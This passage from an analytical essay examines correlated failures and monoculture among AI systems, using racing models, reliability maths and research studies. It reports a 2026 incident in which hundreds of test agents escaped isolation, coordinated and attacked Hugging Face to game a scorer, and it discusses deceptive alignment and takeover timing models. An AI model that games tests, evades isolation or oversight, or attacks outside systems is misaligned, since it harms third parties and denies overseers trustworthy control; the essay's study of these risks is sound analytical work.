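| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in all three cases. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks to improve its chances. Knowing more also raises the danger, particularly with two teams, because teams have a reason to take risks when they know they are weak and to hurry when they know a rival is close behind.

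Extra teams can, however, make the outcome slightly safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Lower hostility reduces the danger in every case. Halving e in the table's example cuts the chance of disaster with five fully informed teams from 67% to about 45%.

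The percentages depend on invented values, so only their direction is informative about real companies. The model also assumes that there is one prize, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that every precaution slows a team down. It leaves out agreements between teams and government intervention. In reality, several companies release powerful models within months of each other, and any of them could cause an accident. If a two-month lead is worth a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5, coming second is also much less of a loss than the model assumes. But a company that expects the doubling time to fall sharply still has a reason to race now.

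AI companies can see each other's positions fairly well through public benchmarks and leaderboards, although they don't know what their rivals have yet to release, so they are close to the case where everyone's capability is known. They also use similar recipes, which should keep the gaps between them small, as in the earlier example of five laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability independently, so their results don't include this effect. But under their rule for fully informed teams, the winner is less careful when the gap is smaller. Similar recipes could therefore raise the risk of a reckless race, even though they make a runaway leader less likely.

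Hiding progress might help, but it has drawbacks. Secrecy lengthens the lag between the leader and its followers, which makes dominance easier if progress speeds up. Armstrong and colleagues also note that it can damage the trust rivals need to reach any agreement, including one to slow down together. They think it is more useful to reduce hostility between teams, by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and to encourage teams to merge.

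## How can one fault disable or corrupt many systems at once?

AI systems from different companies could fail together even if no company dominates the others. A bank might buy three AI systems to check the same payments, hoping that two will catch whatever the third misses. The safety added by the extra two depends mostly on whether they fail for the same reasons as the first.

Engineers can estimate this with the beta-factor model, which dates from nuclear safety work in the 1970s. Each system fails with probability p, and a fraction β of its failures comes from causes that hit every system at once. The chance that three systems all fail together is then about

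βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The first part covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers three separate failures that happen at the same time. If each system fails 1% of the time and they share no causes of failure, all three fail together once in a million times. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, all three fail together about once in a thousand times.

| Number of systems | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
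|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 930 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Extra backups soon stop helping much. If 10% of failures are shared, adding a fourth system makes almost no difference, but reducing the shared fraction, β, to 1% makes a joint failure about ten times rarer. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always affects every system, when a real one may affect only some. Nobody has a good estimate of β for AI systems. Current AI models often make the same mistakes, but some of that overlap comes from hard questions rather than shared flaws.

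On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Many had to be repaired by hand. Less than 1% of all Windows machines crashed, but the damage was enormous because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed.

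Market share would have been a poor guide to this risk. A company could also have bought its computers from several manufacturers and lost them all, because the fault was in software installed on all of them for protection. AI companies that run a model on their own servers can also spread a mistake quickly, because one change to the model can reach all its users at once.

### Why firms choose the same system

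A firm could avoid some of this risk by using a different system from its competitors, but it may have good reasons not to. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can each gain by adopting a more accurate algorithm and still end up worse off once they all use it, even if the algorithm never breaks down.

In the basic model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewer or with an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate in its ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than the reviewers, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

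Suppose there are three candidates, and both firms care only about hiring the best one, Ana. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. Say each wrong pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a reviewer and by 0.45 for the algorithm. A reviewer then ranks Ana first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 60.5% of the time. The table shows your firm's chance of hiring her.

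| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Your firm uses its own reviewer | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Your firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Your firm and its rival each do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.9% chance of hiring Ana, compared with 44.2% if both had kept their reviewers.

Ana has two chances to be hired when two firms use separate reviewers, because if the firm that hires first underrates her, the other firm's reviewer may not. If both firms use the same algorithm and it ranks her last, she gets neither job. This happens 12.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for two separate reviewers both missing her. But neither firm can fix this by going back to its own reviewer while the other keeps the algorithm. The algorithm is better than a reviewer, so the rival would hire Ana more often, leaving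 the firm that switched with fewer chances to hire her.

The loss in this example is tiny, and it depends on the algorithm being only a little better than the reviewers. If the algorithm put Ana first more than about 62% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. Below about 59%, a firm whose rival had adopted the algorithm would do better to keep its own reviewer.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest. In one, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. They also describe a ranking model in which sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and conditions in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture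 doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

Sharing an algorithm probably does little harm day to day. The incentive to share one matters more when the algorithm might also fail badly. A firm that switches to the popular system considers its own gain in accuracy, but has little reason to consider the extra harm to everyone else if all the firms then fail on the same day.

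### Inherited weaknesses and shared goals

Different products can share faults if they are derived from the same model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of models distilled from one teacher had more weaknesses in common than the models they started from. In a small experiment with image classifiers, this happened even though each individual model stayed about as hard to break, so testing models one at a time could miss the problem.

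Hubinger worried that AI systems might inherit their goals in much the same way. He expected that if the first advanced systems were very similar, they would be either all aligned or all misaligned, to about the same degree. People with aligned AI would then be unlikely to face rivals with misaligned AI. But much would depend on the first advanced system, because a fault that its makers missed could be present in nearly every later system.

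One commenter asked whether a competitor might copy the first system's abilities but skimp on the work that made it safe, which would leave aligned and misaligned systems existing side by side. Hubinger replied that anyone building an AI would want it to be aligned, and that copying the existing method would be the easiest and least risky way to align it. His argument is less convincing if the developers are racing.

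Hubinger also expected similar systems to cooperate easily. The first commenter objected that people are very similar and still fail to reach agreements. Hubinger thought AI systems would be much more alike than people are. He added that the most dangerous negotiations would be between aligned and misaligned systems, and he didn't expect both kinds to exist at the same time.

### Seven hundred agents

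In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

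The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scoring worked. They often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

METR looked at 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of them joined. Of all 1,200 agents, 700 took part, but most of the other 500 or so had presumably stopped before the attack or arrived after it. Their absence is therefore only weak evidence that copies of a model often make different choices.

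METR gives one clear example of an agent that stayed out of the attack because it considered it malicious. Another took part but wouldn't shut down or delete any of Hugging Face's machines. These cases show that copies don't always act alike, but they are too few to offer much protection, since two dozen refusals wouldn't have stopped several hundred other agents.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and the other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. Sol accounted for about 10% (122 of 1,196) of the transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for use of the main message board. Its smaller share of the attackers might mean Sol was less willing to join the attack, but the figures are rough, and the Sol agents may have been active at different times.

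The hundreds of decisions behind the 90% were also not independent, because the agents had similar tasks and were reading each other's messages. Some may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. A fault that spreads from one system to the next can look much like a fault that all of them had from the start. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to put isolated copies in the same situation and count how many attacked. METR had no access to the research model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident.

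There are some signs that the agents' similarity mattered apart from peer pressure. Two agents set up separate message boards within hours of each other, the second without knowing about the first. Two others seem to have come up with the idea of personal mailboxes independently. Agents also understood short messages that appeared to lack the necessary context. METR suggests that being copies of the same or similar models may have helped them fill in the gaps.

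The agents also all mistakenly believed that a second check would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed, but they spent the next few days trying to defeat the imagined check. They had read the same paper about the test and repeated the same conclusion to each other, and having hundreds of agents on the problem didn't correct the mistake.

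Hubinger's expectation about cooperation fits this case fairly well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR analyzed the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. But the cooperation was often clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work and confused each other's identities, and one gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead with it.

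The agents also had little reason to compete, since a general method of cheating would have helped all of them. Their behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how copies would act when working for opposing sides, such as a buyer and a seller.

A common-cause failure seems to have helped end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. By then, all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators were gone. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

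### Would there be a warning?

Hubinger's most disputed claim was that similar systems would probably give no warning of deceptive alignment, in which an AI appears to share its makers' goals while hiding different ones. If all the systems were deceptive and had similar goals, they could wait for the best moment and then act together, and it might be too late to recover by the time anyone noticed.

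The first commenter replied that similarity alone wouldn't prevent warnings, and listed five ways a warning might arise. Hubinger thought similarity would make three of them less likely.

| How a warning could arise | Hubinger's view of what similarity would do |
|---|---|
| An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something obviously bad | Unsure, but he wouldn't call this a warning about deception |
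| A misaligned AI attempts a deception and people catch it | Makes it less likely, because a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle |
| A misaligned AI that is about to be replaced takes a desperate gamble | Makes it less likely, because its replacement would probably have similar goals |
| A person demonstrates the misalignment convincingly | No effect |
| Another AI demonstrates the misalignment | Makes it less likely, as the commenter agreed |

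Part of this disagreement was about the meaning of "warning". The commenter included a convincing discovery in a laboratory, while Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm caused by a deployed model. But they also disagreed about whether AI systems would be able to keep quiet.

Another commenter defended Hubinger with the example of a mutiny. Unhappy sailors who plan to seize a ship wait until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may see no failed attempts before the successful one. Similarly, AI systems might become good at deception, and at judging their own strength, before they became strong enough to take over. The first serious attempt would then succeed, even if all these abilities had improved gradually.

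The first commenter accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but expected smaller deceptions to be discovered, as they are among people. Assuming gradual progress and no solution to the problem by then, the commenter estimated a 90% chance of an AI committing something like embezzlement, a 60% chance of an incident with major damage, and a 20% chance of a failed attempt to take over the world.

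Events since then support the commenter's view of ordinary misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped their test environments or made up results. The Hugging Face attack harmed an outside company, and the agents' similarity made it more conspicuous because hundreds of them joined in.

The attack differed, however, from the deception Hubinger described. The agents looked for ways to falsify records of their work, but in the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people, and they wrote openly about it in their reasoning. Each agent also had a limited budget for its task, so one that waited for a better moment might have run out. An AI with longer-term goals would have more reason to be patient, and we can't infer from 44 incidents among impatient systems how many patient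 ones there are.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. That could be true if more capable agents learn to avoid detection. It could also be too pessimistic, since there have now been many warnings, and more may come as long as agents sometimes misjudge what they can get away with.

A warning does little good unless the people who receive it fix the right problem. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May 2026. On 4 July, they overloaded an internal software store and took it down, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the weakness it had found, wiped the store and let experiments restart on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The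 repairs had not addressed the agents' readiness to misuse the store. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Similarity between AI systems can also make warnings harder to interpret. The transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

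### Services that everyone uses

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both, however different the models were.

When a cloud company or network service fails, the effects are immediate but usually brief. A stoppage in chip production would take longer to have an effect, because models would keep running on the chips developers already have. The shortage would appear as companies tried to expand or replace old machines, and it could last much longer than an outage because so much of the industry depends on one manufacturer, TSMC.

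A shared service can also let systems communicate when they should have no contact. In the OpenAI incident, OpenAI gave the agents separate workspaces but let them all fetch software from the same store, which wasn't designed to keep its users from communicating. The store became the main channel between the agents. Engineers who want independent backups therefore have to look for ways one system can influence another, as well as for parts whose failure would stop them all.

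Model hubs such as Hugging Face carry a further risk because developers build products on the models they download there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about a test, but an intruder with other aims might alter a popular model. Every product built on the altered version could then have the same hidden fault. CrowdStrike's customers knew at once that something was wrong because their screens went blue, but a model that gives slightly worse or biased answers could stay in use for months.

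Companies can also use the same outside firm to test their systems. Google and Meta both had incidents in 2026 that involved the testing firm Irregular. This doesn't show that Irregular was at fault in either case, or that the two incidents had the same cause. But if several developers hire one firm, a mistake in its procedures can affect all of them, even if their models are unrelated. Shared tests can also cause the same problem at several companies. Any developer that used the same version of ExploitGym would have given its agents the same impossible tasks, and so the same incentive to cheat.

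### Do the errors spread to people?

People are the usual backup for AI systems, so it matters whether they adopt the systems' mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this in forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro calculates that the three models combined are worth only about 1.3 independent forecasters, while the standard formula gives about 1.2.

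This exaggerates how much the models have in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters forecast about 50% for every question, both will be about 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated, even if the only flaw they share is not knowing the future. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, not these questions.

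Spiro then tested whether people's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecast just before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts had shifted slightly towards the models', but also towards the correct answers, as forecasts should when more information comes in. After Spiro adjusted for that, the remaining shift towards the models was small and could easily have been chance (p = 0.36).

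The study would probably have missed a weak influence, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models', so they had little reason to defer to AI. The timing is a more serious problem. The second set of forecasts came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, before the models that Spiro used for comparison existed. The result therefore provides very little evidence about people who have now been consulting AI for years.

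Spiro's last comparison suggests an influence in the other direction: the models may have learned their biases from what people had written. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters were most biased on largely the same subjects as the models were later, with a correlation of 0.87. For example, both overestimated the chances of technological events by about 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT the resemblance disappeared, but the comparison covers only five subjects, and only 60 of its questions are from the later period, so the change may be noise.

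If models did learn their biases from people, a person who checks a model's forecast is a weaker safeguard than they appear, even if they have never used AI. They may find the forecast convincing because they would have made the same mistake.

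## When does variety protect, and when does it add danger?

Variety protects people when one sound AI system is enough to keep them safe, and adds danger when one bad system is enough to harm them. A hospital with ten unrelated scan-reading systems can still read scans if nine break down. But if ten unrelated laboratories each build a system capable of designing a new disease, people are safe only if none of the ten systems designs one.

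Suppose the world relies on ten AI systems, and each design has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. If all ten share one design, either all have the flaw or none does. If they have ten independent designs, it is extremely unlikely that all are flawed, but likely that at least one is. The middle columns of the table use the beta-factor model to show what happens when some flaws affect every design.

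| Chance that | One shared design | Half of flaws shared | A tenth of flaws shared | Ten independent designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten are bad | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| six or more are bad | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.015% |
| at least one is bad | 10% | 43% | 61% | 65% |

Every column has an average of about one bad system. Variety replaces a small chance of ten bad systems with a large chance of one or two, but it doesn't make the systems better.

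Shared flaws also reduce the protection from variety much more than they reduce the added danger. If a tenth of flaws affect every design, the chance that all ten designs are bad rises from one in ten billion to one in a hundred, but the chance that at least one is bad hardly falls. Complete failure is still ten times less likely than in a uniform field.

Many dangers fall between these extremes. If a disaster takes two bad systems, ten independent designs are still worse than one shared design, with a 26% chance of disaster instead of 10%. If it takes three, ten independent designs are safer, with a 7% chance.

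### Sorting the dangers

| Danger | What has to go wrong | Effect of independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| A service stops | Every alternative fails | Safer, if users can switch |
| Everyone believes a false answer | Most systems make the same mistake | Safer |
| Someone releases a dangerous model for download | One developer makes a bad decision | More dangerous |
| An AI attacks, and others can stop it | Too few sound systems are ready in time | Usually safer |
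| An AI attacks, and nobody can stop it | One system is bad | More dangerous |

Even for a service, one surviving provider may not be enough. If ten providers each serve a tenth of the customers and one goes down, the other nine need about 11% spare capacity to take over its work. If nine go down, the tenth will probably be overwhelmed.

Variety increases the danger of misuse. A person who wants help with a weapon can ask ten models with separately designed safeguards, one after another, and needs only one to agree.

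Whether other systems can stop an attack depends partly on timing. In a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AI systems that both want power. The first to become dangerous starts preparing an attack, and the second reaches the same stage later and starts preparing a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose one system needs 30 days to prepare an attack and a second needs 10 days to prepare a defence. If the second system is 15 days behind the first, its defence is ready on day 25 and the attack fails. If it is 60 days behind, the attack comes 40 days before the defence is ready. The length of the takeoff does not affect the result because both systems go through it.

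Similar training methods should help the defender here, since they shorten the lag between developers. But similar systems may also share weak points, so an attack that works on one could work on all. The model leaves this out, and it assumes that the first system always attacks as soon as it can and that a finished defence always holds.

### If one AI in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that many superintelligent AIs would be safer than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. A single dominant AI would then have a 90% chance of being misaligned. But in a large population of AIs, about 10% would be aligned, so people would almost certainly have some AIs on their side. With 1,000 independent AIs, the number aligned would nearly always be between 70 and 130.

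The argument depends on what 100 aligned AIs could do against 900 others. With ten AIs, the numbers from the first table apply in reverse.

| What people need | One AI | Ten independent AIs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned AI | 10% | 65% |
| An aligned majority | 10% | 0.015% |
| No misaligned AI at all | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a minority could be enough, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. They admit that the AIs might instead fight a long war, with people as the civilian casualties. They call their preference for many AIs tentative.

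The thought experiment also depends on the AIs differing in alignment. If Hubinger is right that similar systems will be either all aligned or all misaligned, a thousand AIs built the same way give people the same 10% chance as one. Having many AIs helps only if their makers didn't all make the same mistake and a minority of aligned ones can protect people.

### The unilateralist's curse

One bad decision can be enough to cause harm even when everybody means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group in which everyone wants what is best for all and any member can take a step that affects the rest. If each member acts on their own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

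Suppose ten laboratories each have a model they could release for anyone to download. Releasing it would in fact do harm, scored as −1. Each laboratory estimates the effect with a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. Any one laboratory makes this mistake about 16% of the time. If the ten errors are independent, at least one laboratory makes it 82% of the time, and nobody can recall the model once people have copied it.

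The laboratory that goes ahead is the one with the most optimistic estimate. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

If all ten laboratories relied on the same adviser, they would all release the model or all hold it back, and the chance of a release would fall to 16%. It's much better to keep the ten separate opinions and require at least six laboratories to agree, which lowers the chance to about 0.2%. Independent judgement is very useful when the group has to decide together, even though it is dangerous when anyone may act alone.

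Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that they concede history doesn't support the principle. This is a fair objection for ordinary disputes, where a lone dissenter is sometimes right and people can usually undo a mistake. It is weaker for irreversible releases of powerful AI, which have little precedent.

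Too much caution can also do harm. If any of the ten laboratories could veto a release that would do good, and each wrongly objected 16% of the time, they would block it 82% of the time. Requiring only six votes to approve would let it through about 99% of the time. Both figures assume that the laboratories err independently, so a vote among laboratories that all consult the same AI would be much less reliable.

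### Do separate versions fail separately?

Software engineers have been trying to get independent errors since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost was a major obstacle, but people are trying the method again now that language models can write programs cheaply.

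The best-known test of the method is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working alone, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests.

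Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Students from both universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced programmer in the group.

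About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that testing may catch unusual mistakes but miss the ones that many programmers make. If they are right about testing, safety testing could make AI systems better and their remaining faults more alike.

Voting would still have helped a great deal. The published counts imply that the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests. In a randomly chosen group of three, two or more programs would have failed together about 37 times, compared with about once if the programs had failed independently. Variety therefore made failures roughly 19 times rarer, far less than the several hundred times expected in theory.

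Knight and Leveson warned that other programs might give different results. Supporters of the method also attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it incorrectly.

No such experiment can confirm a figure like one in ten billion, because engineers would need about ten billion trials to see even one joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Anyone who quotes the figure for real AI systems is assuming that their failures are independent, because the figure was calculated on that assumption.

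Engineers can design a system to default to a safe state when its programs disagree, instead of following the majority. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railways that used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. A wrong green light then required both programs to make the same mistake, but a fault in either could stop the trains. This trade-off works well for a railway because stopping the trains is safe, but a surgeon halfway through an operation may not have a safe way to stop.

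### Fifteen models answer questions about Colombian law

A majority vote among language models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from about 11 developers. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while the majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%.

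Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too harsh. The average model got about 75% right, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better to trust the vote than to pick a model at random. But a vote among 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%, so most of the possible gain was missing.

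The cause was shared errors. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the questions, as in earlier studies of shared mistakes. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models hadn't seen, and one offered an answer that read "thirty percent (10%)".

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

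Even if one of the models knows the right answer, the user still has to recognise it. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof, so one correct attempt out of 15 is enough. A person asking about Colombian law would need a lawyer to tell them which model to believe, and the lawyer might be able to answer the question without the models. Variety is therefore most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

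### The case for not worrying about monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about everyone using the same algorithm. Raghavan helped start this worry by showing, with another researcher, that firms can end up worse off by sharing a more accurate algorithm.

They mainly dispute the fear that a shared hiring algorithm will lock people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A candidate who comes second at the first firm may come first at the next, because the winner has already been hired. Even with different algorithms, a candidate whom every firm ranks second will get no job if each firm has a different favourite and hires only one person.

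This is a good answer to the claim that sharing an algorithm excludes more people, but it assumes a fixed number of jobs. If lenders approve everyone who scores above a certain mark, a creditworthy person whom a shared algorithm underrates loses every chance of a loan, and nobody else necessarily gets one in their place. Hedden and Raghavan think lending is closer to hiring, because lenders have a limited amount of money.

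Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Ninety algorithms can detect things that one misses. But a single algorithm could combine all 90 assessments, and in their simulations of hiring, this combined algorithm chose slightly better candidates than the 90 did separately. One ordinary algorithm did worse than either. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that collecting all those assessments may be too expensive in practice.

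Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a shared system may give up on good options too early. Suppose a new restaurant is the best in town, but its first few customers have a bad night. If everyone follows the same recommendations, nobody goes back and nobody learns that it's good. If the town has five separate recommendation services, each with an independent 20% chance of this mistake, all five will make it only 0.03% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than one large group to produce the information needed to identify the better of two options. They add that real services avoid some of this problem by deliberately trying options that look slightly worse.

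This does little to settle the worry about AI safety. If a shared hiring algorithm rejects one person, someone else gets the job, but no hospital benefits when a shared flaw shuts down every hospital's software. Hedden and Raghavan confine most of their conclusions to markets like hiring and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Their combined algorithm also needs different algorithms to combine, and it would gradually lose its advantage if developers stopped making them because everyone used the combination. And if all the hospitals ran the combination on the same servers, they could still lose access to it at once.

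### Making models fail on different cases

Developers with only one set of training data can sometimes still train models that make different errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how to train several models that are each accurate and seldom all wrong about the same person. They show that the right remedy for shared errors depends on their source.

Some errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers a program starts with. If a borrower has a 10% chance of a wrong rejection each time a developer trains a model on the same data, five models trained with fresh random numbers will all reject the borrower only 0.001% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker version of this for training methods whose predictions depend mostly on the random numbers and very little on which data the developer happened to collect.

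Retraining with new random numbers doesn't help when the data lack the relevant case. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 belongs to a small group that is creditworthy for unusual reasons. A sample of 1,000 borrowers has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If that happens, all five models may reject the group's members. With 5,000 borrowers, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case nothing can replace this extra data.

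A developer can also split the data and train each model on a different part. Each model will be a little less accurate, but they will be less likely to fail together. For example, a borrower might face a 4% chance of rejection from a model trained on all the data and a 6% chance from one trained on half. Two copies of the first model would then both reject the borrower 4% of the time, while two models trained on separate halves would both do so only 0.36% of the time.

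Splitting the fine-tuning data won't remove a flaw in a shared base model. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that fine-tuning can't fix. Ten products built on the same base then have a 10% chance of all having it, even if ten companies fine-tuned them on different data. With ten independent base models, the chance that all ten products have it is one in ten billion. Cohen and colleagues prove their results for yes-or-no decisions and leave systems that generate text to future work.

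Independent errors can also help the wrong people. If five lenders each make independent mistakes on 10% of applications, an honest borrower will almost never be turned away by all five, but a fraudster who applies to all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one loan.

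## Is a varied field harder to monitor and control?

CeSIA's claim that varied systems are harder to monitor and control combines two problems. There may be many kinds of system to understand and many owners to reach. Ten unrelated designs are hard to inspect, but if a single company runs them all, a regulator that finds a fault has only one company to deal with. If a thousand companies each download the same open-weight model, researchers have only one design to study, but nobody can make all thousand install a correction.

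Variety in design makes AI systems harder to understand. Having many owners makes them harder to reach, even if the systems are identical.

### A hundred weeks of testing

An invented example shows what variety can cost the people who test AI systems. Let the chance of finding a flaw after w weeks of testing be

1 − e^(−w/20)

Testers who spend 100 weeks on one design will find its flaw 99% of the time. If they instead spend 10 weeks on each of ten designs, they'll find each design's flaw 39% of the time.

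In the earlier example of ten systems, each with a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, the average number of bad systems was one whether or not they shared a design. But if the testing budget is limited and developers fix every flaw that testers find, the average number of bad systems left in use is about 0.007 with one shared design and 0.6 with ten separate ones.

The result depends on how much testers learn about one design by studying another. In the table, a week spent on one design also counts as a fraction of a week spent on each of the other nine.

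| Worth of a week's work to each other design | Effective weeks per design | Chance of finding each flaw | Chance that at least one flawed design gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 39% | 47% |
| A tenth of a week | 19 | 61% | 33% |
| A quarter of a week | 32.5 | 80% | 18% |
| Half a week | 55 | 94% | 6% |
| A full week | 100 | 99% | 0.7% |

If half of what testers learn from one design carries over to the next, they can test ten designs nearly as well as one. But with ten designs, it is still more likely that at least one is flawed and gets through testing, because each design adds another chance. With a single shared design, the chance is only 0.07%.

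Many monitoring methods probably carry over between today's models, since most are transformers and developers train them in similar steps. A tester who has learned to read one model's written reasoning for signs of cheating can try the same method on another. But tools that examine the inside of a network may need more work for each new model.

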